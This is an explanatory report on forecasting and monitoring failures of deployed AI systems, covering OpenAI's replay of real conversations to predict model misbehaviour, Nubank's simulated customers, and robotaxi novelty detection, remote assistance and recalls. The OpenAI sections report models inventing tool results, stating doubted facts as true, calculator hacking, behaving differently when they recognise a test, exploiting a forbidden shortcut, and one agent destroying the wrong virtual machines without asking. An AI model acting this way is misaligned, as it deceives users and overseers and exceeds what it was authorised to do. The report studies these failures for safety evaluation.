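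The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). On two other measures of test awareness, based on signs in the model's reasoning, replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

In hindsight, the audit would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. This is the best evidence that replay can reveal a failure nobody had listed, but it is a single example, and calculator hacking was easy to find because in GPT-5.1 it was the most frequent misbehaviour in the study. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that a new behaviour occurring in about three of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in its sample of 700,000. It assumed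 that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, but nobody has tested this assumption on a subtle behaviour.

### Where assuming no change did as well

An easier way to forecast a new model's failures is to assume that it will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would do better than this for GPT-5.4, but overall it didn't. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so the data don't support an advantage).

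The table shows some of the successes and failures, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true despite doubting them in its reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
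| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of false reports about tools almost exactly, which no one could have done from the old rate. But its predicted rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low, while the old rate would have been off by a factor of about three. Even without calculator hacking, assuming no change scores slightly better on average, mainly because replay did so badly on invented facts.

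Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and a developer can't know beforehand which ones those will be. A warning from replay is a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring result is weaker evidence when the method has just missed a large rise.

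The typical error was smaller. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed since the old model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered again in conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

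forecast ÷ real rate = (second replay ÷ real rate) × (forecast ÷ second replay).

In the first ratio, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay software, its tools or its settings. In the second, the model and the software are the same and only the conversations differ. If the software halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

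The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, which it has since corrected, between the system it used to generate replies and the one that serves real users.

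Williams and colleagues take this as good news, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will type. This applies to models that resemble their predecessors. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart, so users had little time or reason to change their habits.

In the typical category, the rates varied more from week to week during one model's release than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

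### Why tools are hard to replay

Replaying a text-only reply requires only the conversation. An AI agent also acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. If a user asked the old model to clear out a folder last month, a faithful replay requires the folder as it was that day. Running an unreleased model on the live system would risk the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

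OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time.

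They then showed a language model judge one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance.

The judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots about what real tools do. A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4's own sessions and compare how often it misbehaved in the simulation and in real use. The two rates were similar, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about" within the margin of error.

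### Nubank's invented customers

Companies that build on someone else's model face the same difficulty with their own tools. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses AI agents to answer customers' questions about their cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests new versions of these agents before customers see them. One language model plays a customer with a problem, the agent responds, and a simulator invents a plausible result whenever the agent calls a tool. OpenAI, by contrast, continues real conversations.

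The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. About a quarter of real conversations contained only one customer message, while the median simulated customer sent six. Bank staff who read 100 transcripts correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

A crude imitation can still rank versions usefully. Across four versions of the card agent, simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, though, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time.

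Live trials offer better support for using simulation to choose what to try next. The bank screened 29 configurations of a later agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tried one of them on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. In simulation, that configuration had failed to retrieve the right information in 35% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the agent in use, and engineers worked on this problem before the trial.

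The simulation stops at what Alcobaça and colleagues call the tool boundary. Suppose the agent asks the bank's system to replace a lost card. The simulator replies that the new card is on its way, the invented customer is satisfied, and the run passes. The real system might respond so slowly that the agent tries again and orders two cards. The simulation can't reveal this because no real system received the order. Alcobaça and colleagues list delays, stored data and side effects among the things the simulation doesn't test, so the bank needs other tests for them.

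### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published replay forecasts as a pilot in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. OpenAI repeated the forecasts in the card for GPT-5.5, using GPT-5.4's conversations.

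The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, contains fuller forecasts. For example, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that faults affecting both equally would cancel out. It also replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations to measure the error from the replay environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception.

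OpenAI had changed its methods so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use. It promised to make such checks a priority. Without them, a forecast shows only how the model performed in a test. OpenAI could avoid the problem by keeping each forecast's graders and settings until it has compared the forecast with real use.

Its forecast for coding agents was closer to being properly tested. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and monitoring inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

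In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The section covers only coding inside OpenAI, and it doesn't compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT with what happened after release.

Astra may also have behaved differently in the replay because it recognised a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models produced those original sessions, so Astra may mention tests more often in any setting. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This only partly resolves the doubt, because a model can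 recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring how often Astra mentions tests in real coding sessions would show whether the replay itself caused the higher rate.

### Uses that no old conversation contains

Replay is better than written prompts for finding problems that arise in the ways people already use a model. Testers need only enough conversations and an auditor that recognises a wrong result. They don't have to guess beforehand that an ordinary request for a sum will lead to a fake web search.

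Replaying real use can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, which could help if the sample contains any conversations of the right kind.

Replaying old conversations may not predict how a much more capable model will behave, because people ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model can run a small firm's accounts for a week without help, hardly anyone will have asked the old model to do that, so a larger sample of the old model's conversations won't help. The replayed conversations also contain the old model's answers, and a user might have asked something different after a better one. In early experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts,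 but those forecasts were for models with similar abilities. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

One experiment shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by using out-of-date conversations. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using the much weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is surprisingly good for such old material, and it means that outside researchers can make rough forecasts without OpenAI's data. But the researchers checked these forecasts only against ordinary chat. They excluded conversations with attached files, business accounts, Codex and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and people may well find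 new uses for new abilities there first.

For situations like these, developers still have to build tests by hand. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model would rarely, if ever, be in that position during everyday coding sessions. But OpenAI designed the test only after learning from the incident what to look for.

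## Recognising novelty during operation and falling back safely

Novelty detection means recognising during operation that the current input differs from the training and test data. Unlike generated scenarios and replayed conversations, it doesn't need anyone to supply the situation before release. A car can slow down for a kangaroo without identifying it, as long as its software detects that the animal is unfamiliar. If this worked reliably, a few cautious responses could cover thousands of situations that nobody had listed.

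The software would have to notice the novelty in time and without constant false alarms. It would then have to act safely in a situation its developers had never tested. Koopman (2025) calls this second requirement "nearly paradoxical" in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

The cheapest detector uses the confidence that a neural network already computes. Take a network that sorts objects into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. It gives each label a score *z* and converts the scores into percentages:

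confidence in a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels.

Suppose a horse walks in front of the car, and the network, which has never had a horse in its training data, gives the three labels scores of 6, 2 and 1. Its confidence that the horse is a pedestrian is

e^6 ÷ (e^6 + e^2 + e^1) = 403.4 ÷ 413.5 ≈ 97.6%.

A detector that flags any confidence below 90% would let this input through. The percentage measures how much better "pedestrian" fits than the other two labels, not how well it fits. The three percentages have to add up to 100, so nothing is left over for "none of these". Scores can also grow as inputs get stranger. If an even stranger animal doubled all three scores, the confidence would rise to 99.96%.

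Koopman says that machine learning tends to be over-confident in novel conditions. Low confidence doesn't always indicate novelty either, since a half-hidden pedestrian in fog may get a low score even though the training data contained plenty of them. If the network misses an object completely, it produces no score to check.

### Distance, disagreement and written limits

Other detectors compare the new input with the training data. For each training image, engineers record some of the numbers that the network computes internally, called features, and find where these cluster. They then measure how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, relative to how widely that cluster spreads. For a single feature,

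distance = |new value − cluster average| ÷ cluster spread.

Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry and wet roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dry roads average 0.8 on some feature and wet roads 0.4, each with a spread of 0.05. A damp road at 0.6 is four spreads from both clusters, and a frozen road at 0.1 is six spreads from the nearer one. A detector that flags anything more than three spreads from the nearest cluster would catch both. But if the engineers had treated all the training images as one cluster, its average would have been 0.6, and the detector would have rated the damp road as the most typical.

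This method depends on the features the network learned. If training never required the network to distinguish a stop sign on a fixed pole from one in a worker's hand, the two may produce nearly the same features. The distance will then be small, even though the car should respond differently to each sign.

Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, because training pushed all of them towards the same answers, but nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones. For example, five networks might estimate the distance to an ordinary pedestrian as 20, 20, 21, 19 and 20 metres, a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres, and the distance to a strange animal as 12, 19, 31, 15 and 26 metres, a standard deviation of about 7 metres.

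However, networks that share training data or assumptions can make the same mistake. If all five calculate distance as though an animal's feet are on the ground, they may give nearly the same wrong distance to a hopping kangaroo. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing power, which is limited in a car.

A simpler method is to check whether the car is within its operational design domain. Software compares the car's location, speed, weather reports and sensor condition with the limits its developers set. Engineers can test this check thoroughly, but it covers only the listed conditions and needs accurate information about them. The Atlanta flood, for instance, arrived before the official advisory, so a check that relied on the advisory would have missed the flood at first.

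Koopman considers the problem of detecting novelty far from solved. He gives the example of fresh concrete, which has trapped cars from two robotaxi companies because the markings around the construction work were not close enough to anything in the training data.

### Ten novel scenes in a million

Researchers often summarise a detector by its rate of false alarms at the setting where it catches 95% of novel inputs. Suppose this rate is 1%, and that 10 scenes in every million are novel. In a million scenes, the detector will produce

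- real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. The detector is accurate on both familiar and novel scenes, but familiar scenes are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If a scene lasts one second, each car has a false alarm every 100 seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all those cars were driving and each false alarm took a worker ten seconds, 30 requests would arrive each second and the workers could answer seven.

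Engineers can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts them from about 10,000 to 100 per million scenes but raises the share of novel scenes missed from 5% to 40%. Engineers could also require an alarm to last for three seconds, which removes brief glitches. But an odd shadow may last that long too, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 42 metres in that time.

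A larger share of alarms is real when novel scenes are more common, as in a storm or a new city. If 1,000 scenes in a million were novel, about 9% of alarms would be real instead of 0.1%. How many false alarms are tolerable also depends on the car's response. A car can slow down slightly and leave a larger gap a few times an hour without much trouble, but it can't stop in the road that often. This favours a graded response, in which weak signs of novelty cause mild caution and only strong ones cause a stop.

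Waymo seems to tolerate many unnecessary requests for help. It says its cars may contact a remote worker even when the software could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms on a normal day, but during the San Francisco power cut the cars sent more requests than the workers could handle. Koopman warns that a company that treats a low number of requests as a sign of progress may pressure its engineers to make the car ask less often than it should.

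Outsiders can't check where companies have set this balance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often their vehicles request human help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Even those figures would leave out novel scenes the software failed to notice. To count these, someone would have to review a sample of drives in which no alarm went off.

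### A simple checker

Developers can also limit what the learned system may do, whether or not it has detected anything novel. In this design, a learned planner proposes a manoeuvre, and a much simpler program checks it against fixed safety rules. If the manoeuvre breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with a safe alternative, such as braking. Engineers can't analyse every possible output of a large neural network, but they may be able to analyse a short program with a few rules.

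One such rule could be that the car must always be able to stop before the nearest solid object in its path. The stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

At 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², this gives

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 12 ≈ 23 metres.

If the lidar detects something solid 20 metres ahead and the planner's output is to continue, the checker makes the car brake. This is attractive for novel conditions because the rule doesn't use the object's label, so the car brakes whether the object is a person in a yellow coat, a horse or a fallen wardrobe.

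The checker's protection depends on its assumptions, however. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance is about 39 metres, and a checker that still assumes 6 m/s² will intervene far too late. A cloud of steam may look solid and cause needless hard braking. The checker also needs working sensors, and if it shares the planner's, one sensor fault can make both fail.

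The harder limitation is that many driving rules aren't about collisions. A flooded road may look like a flat, empty surface. A car that passes a school bus with its stop arm out may keep clear of every object and still break the law and endanger children. Developers could add a rule about school buses, but the checker would then have to recognise a school bus and its signals, which requires the same kind of learned perception whose errors it was supposed to guard against.

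### When stopping is dangerous

A car that can't continue safely usually tries to reach a minimal risk condition, typically a stop out of the way of traffic. Stopping is often safe on a quiet street, but on a motorway the risk depends heavily on where the car stops. For example, a robotaxi might stop in a lane just beyond a bend, where a driver doing 108 kilometres per hour first sees it from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the driver needs 120 metres to stop and would hit the robotaxi at about 56 kilometres per hour.

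Even stopping on the shoulder has risks, because a driverless lorry has nobody to put out warning triangles. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that a US exemption now lets driverless lorries use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder. A truck safety group called the exemption a "hall pass" for the technology.

After a crash, moving out of the lane can be worse than blocking it. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student pedestrian. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

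In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car instead moved after a crash and dragged a pedestrian. Koopman says the company intended the movement to make things safer, and that the car didn't wait for remote help before it began. A rule to pull over after every crash would have endangered anyone lying under the Santa Monica car, but a rule never to move would leave cars in fast traffic. To choose correctly, the software or a person has to determine whether anyone is under the vehicle.

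A stopped car can also do harm by blocking emergency crews, like the Waymo that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut. California has since passed SB 1246, which requires companies to have local technicians who can deal with obstructions and mostly takes effect in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports that companies may face fines if a robotaxi interferes with emergency services for more than 30 minutes.

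Some companies have tools for moving a car that has stopped in a bad place. Tesla told Markey that its remote workers can, as a last resort, take control of a nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car from the outer lane of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### Advice or driving

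The developers who replied to Markey describe their remote workers as advisers, though Tesla makes an exception as a last resort. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that remote workers at Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, can't steer, brake or accelerate. They give the lorry information, much as a dispatcher might tell a human driver about an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional, Nuro and Zoox say their cars can also reach a safe state if the connection fails.

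Waymo told Markey in a letter that its workers don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a specific question, a worker answers within seconds, and the software accepts or rejects the answer. Requests range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car continues to handle collision avoidance throughout. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the centres abroad. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.5 metres in the longer. Those delays would matter far more for steering the car remotely than for answering a question about a parked lorry, where they would hardly matter at all.

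Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, compares remote assistance to taxi drivers calling their dispatchers when they are unsure, which nobody takes as proof that they can't drive. He argues that if irregular cones leave it unclear which lane is closed, a car that detects its own uncertainty and requests help is better designed than one that freezes or guesses. He also argues that developers would wait forever if they had to handle every edge case before deployment, while people kept dying in ordinary crashes.

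Koopman agrees that robotaxis need remote help, but rejects the idea that remote advisers have no part in the driving. In San Francisco, a remote worker told a Waymo that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman says that anyone whose input can directly cause a crash is in some sense a driver.

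The term used for a remote worker has legal consequences. Infobae reports that SB 1246 distinguishes remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold an American licence, from workers who send guidance without taking direct control. For safety, the worker's job title matters less than what a wrong answer can make the car do. Wrongly telling the car that a light is green can put it in front of crossing traffic, whereas a mistaken report about a dirty seat is harmless.

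### Four conditions for remote help

Koopman lists four things that have to go right:

1. The car must recognise when it needs help.
2. The remote worker must understand the situation.
3. The worker must have enough time and control to resolve it.
4. The company must keep dangerous mistakes by workers rare, because the car may be unable to catch them.

The first condition again depends on novelty detection, and adding remote workers doesn't help if a car fails to request help. In one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, three Waymos entered an active construction closure, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A passenger in a May incident recalled that his car sped up despite construction signs and lights. If these cars drove in without requesting help, better training for remote workers would not have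 kept them out.

The worker may need more than a live view to understand the situation. Koopman's examples include a person on the ground who may have tripped or been hit, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. The worker might have to replay the last minute of video to find out what happened. Koopman thinks people may need 45 seconds or a minute to take over when a scene is chaotic, much longer than the ten seconds often quoted for an empty highway.

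The time each request takes affects how many workers a company needs. If a request takes 20 seconds, 70 workers can answer 12,600 an hour, or 4.2 for each of 3,000 cars. If it takes a minute, they can answer only 1.4 per car. A disaster like the power cut is likely to raise both the number of requests and the time each one takes. Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available or brings in more workers when its staff are busy, which should help if demand grows gradually.

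Developers can reduce the need for help by learning from past requests. Motional says that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that better avoidance has reduced that share to about 6%. These are shares of all sessions, so they don't measure how much help the cars need overall.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The following account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary document written before the investigation had determined the cause.

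At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, the bus had stopped in the right westbound lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street had no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, this one heading east. The worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

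Koopman's first condition held, since the Waymo stopped and sent the worker a question, which was better than what the human drivers around it did. The third also held, because the car was stationary, so the worker could have taken longer to answer, and a "yes" would have resolved the question correctly.

The second condition probably failed, though the NTSB's account doesn't explain why the worker answered wrongly. The view may have been poor, or the worker may have misread the question or taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence or saw outdated images. A worker in Michigan presumably had a licence. Images delayed by a fraction of a second can hardly explain the answer, because the signals were still active when the car set off.

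The fourth condition clearly failed, because the worker made a mistake and the car acted on it. All seven developers had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says the incident casts doubt on this. The assurance may well hold when a worker suggests a path through a cyclist, because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But in Austin the software had asked the worker about the fact it was unsure of, and the lane ahead was presumably clear. Koopman similarly argues that if the software has to ask what colour a traffic light is, it is unreasonable to expect it to recognise a wrong reply.

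It could still weigh the reply against its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 95%, and workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%.

That is far too high to drive past a bus full of children. If the software's own estimate had been 60%, the result would be about 1.5%, which is still uncomfortably high. The car should stay stopped until it has better evidence than a single "no", because passing the bus wrongly could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily delays the car by only a few seconds.

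If a second worker also answered "no", the 16% would fall to about 0.2%, provided the two made their mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same unclear video might well make the same mistake. The car could instead wait until its cameras showed the stop arms folding back, which would not depend on either worker.

In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into a recall that Waymo had issued the month before because its cars were passing school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

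## Finding failures after release and showing that a repair holds

When cars in service drive past loading school buses, their developer has to notice, find the cause, change the software and show that the change worked. Waymo has had repeated trouble with the last step. It completed a repair for school buses in November 2025 and another for freeway construction zones in June 2026, but after each repair its cars failed again in similar situations.

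### From a first failure to a repair

In-service monitoring, the systematic collection and analysis of data on a system's behaviour after release, works as a loop. The company records what its cars do, detects failures, judges their severity and looks for their causes. It restricts operation if necessary, repairs the software, retests it and resumes normal service. The school-bus case went through most of this loop in less than three months. Waymo gave its account of the dates and causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

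A car's sensors produce too much data to keep, so engineers choose beforehand which events to save, such as hard braking. Failures can be hard to find in those records because the software may not flag a decision to drive on that it wrongly classified as correct. Engineers therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on the software's assessment. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded many of the later cases. Koopman warns in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably more in places where buses have no cameras.

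NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus close to children who were getting off. The agency acted on a single report because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and it judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

In October, engineers investigating why Waymo's cars were passing school buses more often found a cause. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August, in which Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the path. Engineers call this a regression, a fault caused by a change that breaks something that used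 to work.

Koopman says Waymo acted only after public pressure began. The filing partly contradicts him, since the company's own monitoring had detected the September event. But the filing doesn't give the October date when engineers identified the fault, so an outsider can't tell whether they did so before the federal investigation opened.

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a hotfix, a repair issued outside the normal schedule. The filing mentions "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November and said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the company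 received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin on 1 December. The next day, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

Waymo had kept its cars in service around school buses throughout. On 20 November, the Austin school district asked it to stop operating during the hours when children get on and off buses, until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall. The district says Waymo refused to stop. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated loading school buses as outside its operational design domain as soon as the pattern was clear. It could have routed cars away from bus stops, whose times school districts publish, or put safety drivers on board.

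Waymo defended itself by citing its overall safety record. That record is a serious argument against a complete shutdown, because passengers who switched to human drivers would face more than five times the rate of injury crashes, but a much weaker one against avoiding bus stops, because that would mostly have made some trips longer.

### Warnings that come before a crash

No Waymo hit a child while passing a bus, so a count of collisions would have given no warning. Suppose that one illegal pass in 1,000 ends in a collision. The Austin district had recorded 24 passes by January 2026, and the chance that none of them would do so is

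0.999^24 ≈ 98%.

Crash counts are a lagging indicator because they rise only after harm has happened. Safety engineers also look for leading indicators, such as near misses, which can reveal a problem earlier. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every crash, it can measure the near-miss rate as precisely as the crash rate in a hundredth of the distance. But this helps only if near misses and crashes have the same causes. A near-miss count would also leave out a car that passes a stopped school bus smoothly and with plenty of room, because the car doesn't brake hard or come close to anyone.

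UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, provides a way to catch such failures. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers choose measurements that would show whether its claims and assumptions are false. For example, a safety case might claim that the car stays stopped until a school bus has folded its stop arm back. The company would set a limit on how often the car may move too soon and count the times it does. If the count passes the limit, that part of the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. The same method works for assumptions about people, such as how often remote workers give wrong answers. It would have caught the error of 12 January 2026, when a worker told a car that a loading bus had no active signals.

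These measurements need a sensible denominator. Waymo responded to one violation by saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That figure covers every kind of street, so we learn almost nothing from it about school buses. Koopman instead divided Waymo's 24 violations by its roughly 200 cars in the area, which gives 12 per 100 cars. He put the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%.

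His comparison exaggerates the gap because robotaxis drive for much of the day. Waymo's 3,000 or so cars drove two million miles a week, or about 650 miles each, perhaps three times as much as a private car. Per mile, the gap is closer to fourfold than twelvefold. The best measure would be violations per loading bus encountered, but neither side has published the number of encounters. A fourfold gap would still contradict Waymo's belief that its cars were better than people at handling loading buses, though some of the 24 violations happened before the repair.

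### Releasing an update in stages

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose an update causes one failure per 100,000 miles in a fleet that drives two million miles a week, and the company needs five weeks after the first failure to understand the problem and act. Waymo took about that long between the first known school-bus event and its decision to send out a hotfix.

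| Share of the fleet with the update | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures in the next five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 weeks | 1 |
| 10% | 3.5 days | 10 |
| 100% | 8 hours | 100 |

In each case, the first failure comes after 100,000 miles on average, so a staged release doesn't reduce the driving needed to discover the fault. It prevents the failures that would otherwise happen while the company works out what is wrong. Reacting faster has a similar effect. If the company could return the whole fleet to the previous version within a day, it would have about three further failures instead of 100. But the previous version may have faults that the update was meant to repair.

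The first stage also has to include the conditions in which the update fails. Waymo's release of 20 August reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known school-bus event came on 22 September. Either the cars that had the new software in August met too few loading buses, or they passed some and nobody noticed. A car that drives mainly at night or at weekends can cover a long distance without meeting a loading bus. Developers should move to the next stage only after enough encounters with those conditions, however many miles or days that takes.

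### What companies have to report

American crash-reporting rules would have missed most of these failures. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It originally covered any physical contact, but an amendment in force since 16 June 2025 set thresholds, including $1,000 of expected property damage. A car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything falls outside the order. NHTSA has also opened an investigation into whether companies report what they should, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

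American recall law covers safety defects whether or not they have caused a crash. Once a manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, it must notify the government even if it has already repaired every vehicle, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. The May 2025 recall followed at least seven low-speed crashes in which Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers, and Waymo had finished updating the cars in December 2024. A robotaxi recall can therefore be a public record of a repair made months earlier, and the number of recalls is a poor measure of how unsafe a company's cars are.

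California's rules of April 2026 extend reporting to events such as a car becoming immobilised on the road. Since July, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Once the UN rules of June 2026 are in force, manufacturers will also have a continuing duty to monitor and report.

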